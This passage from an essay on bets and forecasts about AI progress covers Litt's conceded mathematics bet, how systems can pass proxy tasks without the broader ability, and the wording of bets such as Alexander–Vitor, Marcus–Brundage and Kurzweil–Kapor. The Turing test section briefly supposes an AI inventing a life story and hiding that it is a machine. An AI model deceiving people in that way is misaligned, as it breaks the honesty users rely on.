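| Judge | Litt |

The odds imply a 25% probability that AI would succeed, so Litt needed to be at least 75% sure that it would fall short. Besiroglu wrote when he made the bet that his median date was perhaps just after 2030, which means he thought his chance of winning was a little under 50% and the odds were good. Litt thought AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by then, but was quite unlikely to produce one on its own.

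Litt was judging a bet in which he had money at stake. His opponent, Besiroglu, had no right of appeal, unlike Barnett in his bet with Caplan, but Litt promised to lean towards Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear.

In comments on Besiroglu's page, he also wrote that the papers were a proxy for whether the best models had an absolute advantage over top mathematicians in research. He was not sure who should win if the models could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not others, and he hoped the situation would be more obvious than that.

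For a while the evidence seemed to favour him. In July 2025, in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison reposted, Litt denied that AI was clearly close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. He suspected that it still struggled with long-term planning and consistency, among other things. In a later interview with Epoch AI, he said that when he asked a model to prove something in algebraic geometry, it usually looked in the literature for the result, or something very close to it, and added perhaps one or two steps of reasoning.

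By February 2026 he had changed his mind. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes him as writing, "I now expect to lose this bet." He thought he had misjudged even existing models, though he noted that this had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content, which was mostly cautious.

On 1 August, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had produced new results on ten open problems for about $2,000 of computing in total. Litt conceded within days, in a message that appears in Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. He said the bet had not strictly been decided, because he thought no AI had yet written an *Annals*-quality number theory paper. But he also said that he had clearly been wrong about which capabilities that would take, and that it was "just a matter of time".

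### What has happened since he conceded

It took about two months. On 6 October, OpenAI published AI-written papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined them four days later. One paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which states that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that govern how the prime numbers are spaced all have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had never ruled out a whole strip of other values, however narrow. The AI proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Another paper proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.

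The quality of the mathematics was therefore no longer in doubt. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had considered the result about the zeta function "complete science fiction".

The other terms take more checking. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said almost all the results came from one AI agent given one prompt. That should satisfy the ban on detailed guidance. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. But OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and fully solved about 234, or one in 17. If every attempt cost the same, a full solution cost $1,700 to $17,000 on average.

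A commenter on Besiroglu's page, apparently Litt, interprets "repeatable" as an average cost of at most $100,000 per successful paper. Even at the higher figure, OpenAI would have stayed within this limit if one full solution in five was of *Annals* quality. But the success rate in number theory may have been different, and the zeta function result probably cost far more than the others because it did not come from the standard procedure. The bet was also about papers, which have to explain a theorem as well as prove it, and the mathematician Henry Wilton told Proofs and Prompts that the write-ups seemed to vary wildly in quality.

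A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. In 2025 Litt had given such a proof as an example of an achievement that should settle the bet even if the AI never repeated it, provided that the AI worked autonomously. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof together with the company's AI model, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed that the steps were valid.

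Alpöge's account, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), suggests that Claude did not produce the proof autonomously. Alpöge was already working on a way to combine two ideas, and he guided Claude to the right setting for them before it "far outpaced" him. The bet's terms rule out this kind of help, so the proof does not strictly settle the bet on whether AI can do great number theory.

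Litt does not appear to have ruled on any of these results, and he doesn't need to because he has already conceded. The October papers probably met his terms, more than three years early. Insisting on the exact wording in August would have delayed his $750 payment by only a few weeks.

### Why one paper did not mean any paper

Litt told Be Giant that he had assumed a system able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. He now thought this was "definitely not true". The high-quality work AI was doing in August was a fairly small part of what mathematicians do.

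His assumption made more sense for AI than it does for people. Nobody expects the author of one *Annals* paper to be able to write all the others, and Litt told Epoch AI that he didn't know of any mathematician who could prove the theorems he was proving. But the models already knew more mathematics than anyone alive, and a person with that much knowledge would be almost certain to do excellent research. Since the models were not doing any, he inferred that they lacked some essential skills. Once they acquired those skills, he expected them to become capable across the whole subject at once.

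The models acquired some of the missing skills sooner than Litt expected, and managed without others because they were so strong in other areas. In September, he wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) that AI was resolving major open questions autonomously, but he still thought it was arguably worse than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining results.

Passing a task may not show the expected ability if another ability can make up for it. Suppose proving a certain theorem takes ten points of knowledge and originality combined, in any mixture. A mathematician with five points of each can prove it, and so can an AI with nine points of knowledge and one of originality. If the theorem also requires at least four points of originality, no amount of knowledge will let the AI prove it. Only this second kind of theorem tests for originality, and Litt had assumed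 that *Annals* papers contained theorems of this kind.

In practice, knowledge and originality are hard to separate. The mathematician Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that his favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's October solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative. An AI that knows every mathematician's favourite trick can try each of them on every problem. Litt had suggested to Epoch AI that humans may invent in a similar way, since a new technique is arguably a hundred existing things put together.

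AI can also make up for missing skill by trying many problems. A mathematician may spend years on one problem, whereas OpenAI could try thousands. A system with a 1% chance of solving each of 500 problems has a 99% chance of solving at least one, if the attempts are independent. Solving one would show that some famous problem was within the system's reach, but it would probably still fail at a problem that someone else had picked.

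This weakens the evidence from August, because an OpenAI researcher said the company had also tried other major problems without success. It doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, that people had for decades named that problem in advance as the one to watch.

Some observers also thought the August results were narrow because many of them involved finding a concrete object, such as a counterexample that disproves a conjecture, which is often easier to search for and check than a general argument. The October release weakened this objection, since only 78 of its 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues.

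### Three ways to pass without the ability

A system can pass a proxy task without having the broader ability because it solved the task another way, was trained for the test, or had seen the answers. Any of these would undermine Ruth's inference about the house move, but each takes a different check to detect.

| How the system passes | Example from Ruth's bet | A check Ruth could make |
|---|---|---|
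| Another route | It sends every family to the same resort chain | Ask for a trip to a place without resorts, or for help with a house move |
| Training aimed at the test | Its developer has drilled it on family holidays and the main booking sites | Ask for an equally difficult trip of a kind it is unlikely to have practised |
| Leaked answers | It finds a plan online that a travel writer made for the same brief | Write a new brief and compare the results |

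The best way to check whether a system passed a task without the expected ability is to try related tasks that a person with the ability would find about equally hard. Litt did this informally across branches of mathematics. He told Epoch AI that the models were better than he was at proving certain inequalities, where writing code helps, but weak in algebraic geometry, where often no useful code exists. Which tasks a system passes is another clue. In August, Litt (2026) noticed in *The End of Mathematics* that different companies' models kept solving the same problems, and that some of their results completed recent work by people. Both observations suggest that the models could solve only certain kinds of problem.

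Taking away whatever the system might be relying on can also help. If Deep Blue could have examined only a few positions a second, as people do, an ordinary club player might have beaten it.

Training a model for a particular test can still teach it something, just as students learn from practising old exam papers. But the score becomes misleading when training raises it much more than it raises the ability. The usual sign is a sudden improvement on a well-known test with little improvement on equally difficult tasks that nobody has publicized. Litt suspected that something like this partly explained the models' uneven skill, because he had the impression that optimization experts at OpenAI had generated a lot of training data in their own field.

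Bettors can also write terms that exclude such training, as Cotra did for *Slay the Spire 2*. This works well for a game, because developers usually announce when they have trained a system to play it. The exclusion would be almost impossible to enforce for holidays, because outsiders couldn't find out what a company had included in its training data.

When GPT-4 got an A on Caplan's exam, he worried that the answers had leaked into its training data. The model's A on a different midterm made this less likely. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking questions whose answers nobody has published. The First Proof project did this in February 2026 with ten research-level problems that mathematicians chose because they were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Entrants had a week, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved more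 than half, with varying amounts of human help.

First Proof held a second round in June, and thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers. Johnson (2026) reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that four AI systems together received passing grades on seven of the ten problems. Any one system may have solved fewer.

An open problem is safer still, because normally no answer can leak until someone solves it. After OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Alpöge gave the same problems to Fable, one of Anthropic's models. The solutions were public by then, so he cut off its internet access and used a generic prompt. Mowshowitz reports that Fable solved five of the ten within a day. Alpöge thought the two models had found basically the same argument for only one of the five. If Fable had seen OpenAI's solutions, more of its arguments should have matched them.

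These checks make it unlikely that leaked answers explain AI's recent success in mathematics. They don't rule out a different explanation, which Litt gives for much of that success.

### What the doubter still has to explain

Defenders of milestone bets can reply that the doubter usually chose the task. Litt agreed to number theory, a field he knew well, and to a standard that he would judge himself. He expected AI to need years to do the task, but it needed less time. Even if AI still lacks the ability he expected the task to require, he was wrong about what the task required and should reconsider any other forecast he based on the same belief.

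This reply works against Hofstadter and Litt, who both accepted it, but not against Marcus, who thought the image bet was a bad one when it was made in 2022 and had already explained why success on particular prompts would not settle the question. He has nothing to take back, because he objected to the proxy before the result. Deciding only afterwards that the task never needed the ability is much less convincing. Litt warned Epoch AI about this temptation, because people often judge how hard a problem was only after seeing the solution.

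Passing a task without the expected ability is also informative. If neither championship chess nor an *Annals* paper requires the abilities that experts thought it did, other tasks that seem beyond AI may not be. If the system wins by sending everyone to a resort, Ruth has learned that families' wishes are more alike than she thought. She should then expect AI to do well at other jobs where a standard package suits most people, such as booking a conference, but she has learned very little about how well it would handle house moves.

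For many practical purposes, it doesn't matter how a system completes a task. Kasparov still lost the match, and Ruth's family will have somewhere to sleep however the system chose the hotel. Mathematicians can use a theorem without caring how it was found, and four other papers in OpenAI's October release already cite the result about the zeta function.

The objection matters more to people who want something besides the result. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who said that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "not theorems, by themselves". Henry Yuen had spent years trying to prove a result about games played with quantum information, one of the ten that OpenAI announced in August. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that the AI's proof began where his 2016 paper had stopped. He presumed that the proof was correct,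 but he couldn't yet tell why anyone would have thought of that approach, or what else it might prove. An AI that can find proofs but can't explain them well has done only part of what Yuen wanted.

How the system passed the task also matters to anyone whose job is at risk. A travel agent who hears that Omar has won his bet might decide to retrain. But the system had to succeed for only two families out of three, and it may have done so without dealing with a flight cancelled at midnight. Help with that kind of problem could be the main reason people still pay her.

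Ruth can prepare for this argument by writing down what she thinks the holiday would show. Next to her 15%, she could add that if a system passes, she would give it a 60% chance of organizing a house move within the following year. Her belief that the two abilities go together would then be a forecast too, and if a system passes by using the resort trick, she will find out whether that belief was wrong.

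## Writing terms that both sides will accept

Most disagreements about AI start out too vague to bet on. Caplan and Holden Karnofsky took about a month to agree on the wording of their wager about AI's economic effects, and Caplan called his own summary of their disagreement "vague poetry". Good terms state conditions that both people accept at the start and will still interpret the same way years later, even when one of them is about to lose.

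### Alexander and Vitor

In June 2022, Scott Alexander was trying to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator. When he asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, one result was half human and half raven. He wrote that a slightly better language model would probably fix most such mistakes, perhaps after a few months of research. A reader called Vitor thought this naive, considered the problem "AI-complete" (solvable only by a machine as intelligent as a person), and offered to bet.

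In *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained why he accepted. Marcus had published nine simple prompts that GPT-2, an early language model, got wrong. Alexander gave them to a newer model, which got between five and seven right. He expected image generators to improve in the same way, though he added that Marcus might still be right that the models lacked some kind of human intelligence. Alexander and Vitor could therefore bet on pictures without first settling what the results would prove.

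Alexander drafted the terms, which he reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, they would ask the best image generator of the day, which Alexander would choose, for five scenes:

- in stained glass, a library where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven holds a key in its beak
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- in digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
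- in 3D, an astronaut in space with a lipstick-wearing fox in their arms
- in pixel art, a farmer with a red basketball inside a cathedral

The model would draw each scene ten times. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five scenes, at least one of the ten pictures was correct "in every particular". If they disagreed about the result, the writer Gwern would judge. The loser would pay $100. Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, gave the stake as $3,000, but Alexander's copy of the terms lists $100, and he eventually asked Vitor for that amount.

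Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so he had replaced all the humans in his prompts with robots, and he accepted one robot as a farmer partly because it wore a small hat. Vitor did not concede, and other readers thought Imagen had got the scenes wrong.

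Surge AI then asked ten of its labellers to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat, and five accepted the best picture of the llama. The others thought the object on the llama might be a globe, or that the robot might be holding it. None of the other three scenes passed. The company also asked people who had not seen the prompts to guess them from the pictures. In the answers it published, nobody mentioned a farmer, a cathedral or lipstick on the fox. Alexander agreed to wait until 2025.

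| Date | Model | Scenes passed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI's labellers |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI's labellers |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander, who could not reach Surge AI's founder to confirm it |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

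Even the last verdict took some interpretation. Gwern was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Even strict-sounding terms like "correct in every particular" leave room to argue over whether an orange ball counts as red or what a robot has to wear to be a farmer. Alexander applied the phrase unevenly in a single post. He refused to pass DALL-E 2's farmer because the farmer stood in front of the cathedral instead of inside it, then gave Imagen's farmer "a break" because requiring a robot had made the task harder. He was open about both decisions, and the second had some logic. But he had money on the result, and the lenient decision gave him the third scene he needed.

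He and Vitor could have found some of these gaps in 2022 by marking DALL-E 2's failures together before they agreed on the terms. Ruth and Omar can do the same with imaginary holidays. One family gets a flight that lands at three in the morning, another gets a good hotel but no vegetarian meal on the flight, and a third gets everything it wanted for 4% more than its budget. If they each mark the three trips in private and then compare their marks, any difference will show them which words to change before either knows whom the change will help.

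### Counting the best of ten

The most generous part of Alexander's terms was allowing ten attempts at each scene. If the attempts are independent, a model that draws a scene correctly 20% of the time has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, since the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Even a model that gets only 7% of its pictures right would pass about half the time. A model that gets 20% right on each of the five scenes would have a 99% chance of passing at least three and winning the bet. With one picture per scene, its chance would be 6%.

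A bettor who wants to test for reliability can keep the ten pictures but ask for more of them to be right:

| Correct pictures required out of ten | Chance for a model that is right 20% of the time | Chance for a model that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 89% | Almost 100% |
| At least five | 3% | Almost 100% |
| At least eight | Less than 0.01% | 93% |

In practice, a model's success rate varies a lot between scenes. When Surge AI checked DALL-E 3 in January 2024, its labellers accepted 11 of the 50 pictures, or 22%. By the calculation above, the model should almost certainly have won. It failed because nine of the 11 were of the cat and the other two were of the farmer. Allowing ten attempts per scene helped with the farmer, which DALL-E 3 drew correctly only twice, but not with the llama or the raven, because it never put the bell on the llama's tail or the key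 in the raven's beak.

Vitor noticed the problem soon after making the bet but thought it would be wrong to pull out. In a 2022 comment on Marcus's blog, Vitor wrote that counting only the best sample made the AI's job too easy, but that even a "sloppy bet" gave some sort of signal. The bet had made both of them state their intuitions in a falsifiable form, and would make it harder to change their standards later. The generous rule didn't affect the result, because GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly at the first attempt, but the rule could easily have let a weaker model win a year or two earlier.

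### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage grew out of an offer that nobody accepted. After Elon Musk said in 2022 that artificial general intelligence would probably arrive by 2029, Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against him with help from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) recount in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the sum, and other supporters soon raised it to $500,000. Musk would have won if AI could do three of five things: follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write long programs without bugs, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Musk had not replied by the time they wrote.

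The 2024 bet kept four of the five tasks and dropped cooking, because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics and neither man wanted the result to depend on hardware. Marcus also tightened the wording. In 2022 the AI had to watch films and explain accurately what was going on. In 2024 it had to do this with a film it had not seen, without reading reviews, and it had to know when to laugh.

AI must be able to do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027 for Brundage to win:

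| Task | What the judges may have to decide |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | How many films it must follow, and how many mistakes it may make |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including about things the author only implies | Which readings of the novel are correct |
| Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*, without obvious inventions | Whether the writing is good enough |
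| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and solve original puzzles in it | What "almost any" means |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing a case | How many briefs in a row |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who may not be an expert | How to show that there are no bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-standard books, both fiction and non-fiction | Taste, and how much human help is too much |
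| Write Oscar-standard screenplays | The same |
| Make Nobel-standard scientific discoveries that change a field | Whether a mathematical theorem counts, and how much human help is too much |
| Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check | How much extra reading a proof may require |

Marcus and Brundage expect an ordinary adult to manage the first four tasks, an expert the next two, and only the most capable people the last four. Even if AI could do the first six and translate the proofs, Brundage would still need a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery. If the ten tasks were independent and equally likely to be achieved, each would need about an 89% chance of success to give him the 91% chance of winning he needs to break even. This shows how bold his side of the bet was, although the tasks are not independent, since a model that can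 write a fine screenplay can probably write a fine book too.

In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. By that forecast, his terms were far too bold. Fair odds would have required Marcus to stake nearly five times as much as Brundage, but Brundage staked ten times as much as Marcus.

The two men have already amended the terms, replacing "arbitrary" proofs with a test on 20 papers after Daniel Litt raised concerns about the challenge. Litt later conceded his own bet on AI mathematics. The papers may rely only on theorems that are already in libraries of computer-readable mathematics, or that the AI could reach by reading at most N further pages, but the published terms don't give a value for N. The AI has to get all 20 papers right, which is a harsh requirement even for a good system. One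 that succeeds with 95% of papers would have only a 36% chance of passing. Alexander's rule had the opposite problem of being lenient toward poor systems.

No judge appears to have published a ruling on any of the tasks. At the end of 2025, *2025 in AI predictions* judged Marcus correct in his forecast that no single system would do more than four of them by then, and said AI could perhaps pass the reading task. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten (gleem discusses his post in *On Progress Toward AGI*, on a physics forum).

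That is one bettor's opinion, and it doesn't quite address the question in the bet, which is whether a task is feasible at modest cost. Perhaps nobody has spent ten weeks setting up a model to write obituaries. On video games, Marcus himself quoted ARC Prize's finding that GPT-6 Astra surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. A judge could reasonably count this as strong evidence for Brundage, or object that small puzzle games are not "almost any" game.

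The task about scientific discovery has also become harder to judge. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argued that AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge's extensive guidance, so the proof probably fails the bet's condition of "little or no human involvement". OpenAI's October theorems are a better fit, because most of them came from a single prompt. The judges would still have to decide whether any of them changed a field, and whether mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, counts as a science under the bet.

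A member of the physics forum doubted whether most people could do the tasks that Marcus expects of an ordinary adult. The terms can't settle this because they don't require the judges to test any people.

### Settling everything in advance

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made the first wager on Long Bets, with a stake of $20,000. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges hold typed conversations with a computer and with people, and try to tell which is which. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

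Turing did not specify how long the conversations should last or how skilled the judges should be. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out rules that fill in these details:

- **Organizers.** A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or send someone, and together they choose a third member with a middle position. If either man is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone who shares his views.
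- **Participants.** The committee picks three judges and three people for the computer to compete with, whom the judges must not know. None of them may have had their intelligence enhanced by machines.
- **Interviews.** Each judge talks to each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a trial.
- **Result.** The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

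The two men may change the rules only if they find them inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's intention. If either man is unavailable, the committee takes over that power. Few other AI bets include terms for a bettor's death.

Yet the rules leave open the same question that caused trouble for Vitor. Each session must have at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass. If it has an independent 30% chance of passing each of three trials, it has a 66% chance of passing at least one, 22% of passing at least two and 3% of passing all three. Chance matters a lot because even a computer that the judges could not tell from a person would sometimes come last in the ranking. The committee can still set the number when it writes the detailed procedures, but by then both sides may have a good idea of how well the computer will do.

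The rules now also call for an AI that companies have little reason to build, which neither man probably foresaw. To pass, a computer has to invent a life story and hide that it types faster and knows more than any person, but companies want their models to be honest about being machines. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* argued that nobody would train an AI to lie as much as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose under the literal terms of the bet. Kurzweil can call for a test before 2029, but he has to provide the computer and raise the money.

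Kurzweil has not tried to win on a weak claim. In 2014, the organizers of a competition announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, published a transcript of his conversation with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor is still open. In autumn 2025, forecasters on Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. A few months earlier, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* had given him 60%. Doubts about the procedure may explain part of the gap, since the Manifold question resolves in his favour only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won.

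### Tasks that are easy to judge

In Second Thoughts, Steve Newman gives four criteria for a good milestone. It should be clearly defined and easy to evaluate. It should indicate a real effect on the economy or society. It should measure what people care about rather than a convenient proxy. It should have no "degenerate" solutions, which meet the wording by a fluke or a trick.

Newman's example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book that a simple program called Racter produced in 1984. Anyone who bet in 1980 that a computer would publish a work of fiction within five years would have won because of it. Newman doubts that anyone would have published the book if a person had written it. A better bet would have excluded work that is interesting only because a machine made it.

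The criteria conflict. An exam with an answer key is easy to judge, but passing the bar exam is only a proxy for practising law. Newman proposes using real jobs instead, which creates a new problem. He considered measuring the share of open requests on public software projects that AI could complete. But once AI can handle a type of request, people will use it to clear those requests, always leaving the ones AI can't do. The score would stay near zero however good AI became. Newman calls such milestones "self-polluting".

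He thought only two of his proposed milestones met every criterion: a top score in the Putnam (an American undergraduate mathematics competition) and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The Putnam is a doubtful choice because it looks like a proxy for mathematical research, much as the bar exam is for legal work.

Clear terms also tend to favour AI, as Cotra warned about her own list, because developers can more easily train a model on tasks where success is easy to check. Marcus points out that, in mathematics, Alpöge and Claude had both Lean and a library of more than two million lines of computer-readable mathematics, built by hundreds of people or more. There is no such library for weddings or screenplays.

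A bettor who chooses a checkable task should therefore expect AI to do it relatively early, and set the odds accordingly. One who chooses a task because it matters will usually need a person to judge the result. *2025 in AI predictions* records a bet that depends entirely on one person's judgment. In 2025, two people staked $1,000 each on whether Litt will say, at the end of 2030, that AI has produced any interesting mathematical research. The terms fit in one sentence, and no developer can train a model on Litt's private opinion. But the bettors can't predict how his idea of "interesting" will change by then, and he may not want to answer.

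Ruth and Omar's bet falls between these extremes. The budget and the bookings are easy to check, but Ruth's sister will have to decide whether it is reasonable to make a tired family change trains twice. They could mix in a few trips planned by a travel agent and ask her to pass or fail each trip without knowing who or what planned it. If she fails half of the agent's trips as well, Ruth and Omar will learn that the standard was too high for anyone.

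### Letting official statistics decide

Economic bets don't need a sympathetic judge, because a government agency publishes the result whoever it favours. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* reports that in February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not seriously disrupt the American economy within three years. In a passage Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer explains that he wanted economic measures because they are more or less objective, while people can argue forever about what "AGI" means.

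Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists 17 conditions, all of which must hold on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and the economy must be between 30% smaller and 35% larger than in February 2026. Alexander does not seem to have accepted the bet. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) reports that he balked at the terms.

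Several readers thought the limits were absurdly wide. Output could grow by more than 10% a year for three years, far faster than in any modern rich country, and deBoer would still win. He replied in a comment on Kling's post that unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it very hard to set limits that some other disaster would not breach.

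Even so, both Kling and the Manifold traders gave him only about a 60% chance of winning. One reason is that all 17 of his conditions have to hold. If each had a 97% chance and they were independent, the chance of all 17 holding would be 0.97¹⁷, or 60%. The other reason is that one condition is ambiguous. DeBoer promised that no "occupational category" in the official statistics would lose half its jobs. He is probably safe if this means broad groups such as healthcare support, but if it includes narrow ones such as interpreters and translators, he could lose the bet because of one small profession even if the rest of the economy stayed normal. Traders gave this condition a 71% chance on Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, where they bet on each condition separately.

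Economic statistics also reflect changes that have nothing to do with AI. David Manheim, a superforecaster, took the pessimistic side of a bet on American unemployment, partly because he expected rapid progress in AI and partly because he expected a recession, as he explained in the discussion below *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD*. If he wins, the result won't show which of these beliefs was right.

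In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) tried to measure AI more directly by using the revenues of AI companies. Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, which implies a probability of about 17%. The bet counts as a crash any two of these three events: OpenAI's annual revenue falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in a quarter. These figures are easy to check, but they measure whether customers are paying for AI, and a very capable model could still lose its maker money.

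MacAskill and Moll's growth bet handles these problems better than deBoer's offer. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* names one official data series, so the bettors don't have 17 conditions to argue about. If the first published figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the agency's third estimate, and later revisions will not reopen the bet. The terms don't require anyone to prove that AI caused the growth, but this matters less than it would in a bet on unemployment, because recessions raise unemployment every decade or so, while growth of 15% above the previous peak would be very hard to explain without AI. The bettors still have to choose an arbiter to decide the bet if the agency stops publishing the series.

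No economic bet can show when AI became able to do something, because employers may take years to adopt a new system and regulators may stop them. Kling expected deBoer to have the better side of a three-year bet, but he also thought that many or all of deBoer's limits would be broken within six or eight years. If Kling is right, deBoer could win $5,000 in 2029 even though his view of AI would look badly mistaken by 2034.

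## Whose forecasts of AI progress have been closer

DeBoer's offer would not have resolved until 2029, but many other AI forecasts can already be checked. On questions about what AI can do, AI researchers have usually been closer than superforecasters, and since early 2025 people who expected unusually fast progress have been closer than either group. Most wrong forecasts underestimated progress, although some well-informed people expected too much of 2025.

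### Surveys of AI researchers

In a 2023 article for Asterisk, Scott Alexander checked the forecasts from the 2016 expert survey, in which 352 respondents had given dates for 32 milestones. Six milestones had come earlier than the median date and six later. Only one forecast that the respondents had been 90% sure of turned out wrong, which was that AI would by then have beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*.

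Respondents to the 2022 survey answered the same questions and did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones when he wrote, all before the respondents' median date. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. AI had reached some of the nine before the survey began. For example, it could write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, in 2021, but the median forecast in 2022 was 2025. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

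| Milestone | Median date in 2016 survey | Median date in 2022 survey | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

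AI reached the last milestone three years after Alexander's check, with the theorems that OpenAI published in August and October 2026. The median date from 2016 was forty years too late, which makes that survey look less impressive than it did in 2023. But the respondents also gave AI a 10% chance of reaching this milestone within ten years, according to Levermore (2023), and it took almost exactly that long.

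Alexander suspected that the first group had been lucky. In both surveys, respondents put tasks that sounded easy about three years away, moderately hard ones five to ten years away, and hard ones about fifty years away. Those estimates happened to fit progress after 2016, but by 2022 AI had done many of the moderately hard tasks or was months from doing them.

Levermore gave the 2016 respondents a Brier score of 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner, so they judged the overall pace well. They were worse at predicting which tasks would come first. By Levermore's count, AI had reached ten of the 32 milestones, and anyone who knew that total in advance and gave each milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. AI had moved faster than the respondents expected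 in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

Both checks depend on disputable judgments. Alexander accepted that AI could write the history essay, but Levermore did not. Alexander also counted two milestones, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, as done when he checked the 2016 survey but not when he checked the 2022 one. The 2016 survey would have four early results instead of six if he had left them out, and the 2022 survey would look even worse if he had counted them there too.

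Grace's team ran the fourth survey in the series in 2024, and AI Impacts has now published it as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd, the median respondent thought AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. He says AI solved one of the seven in September 2026. Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

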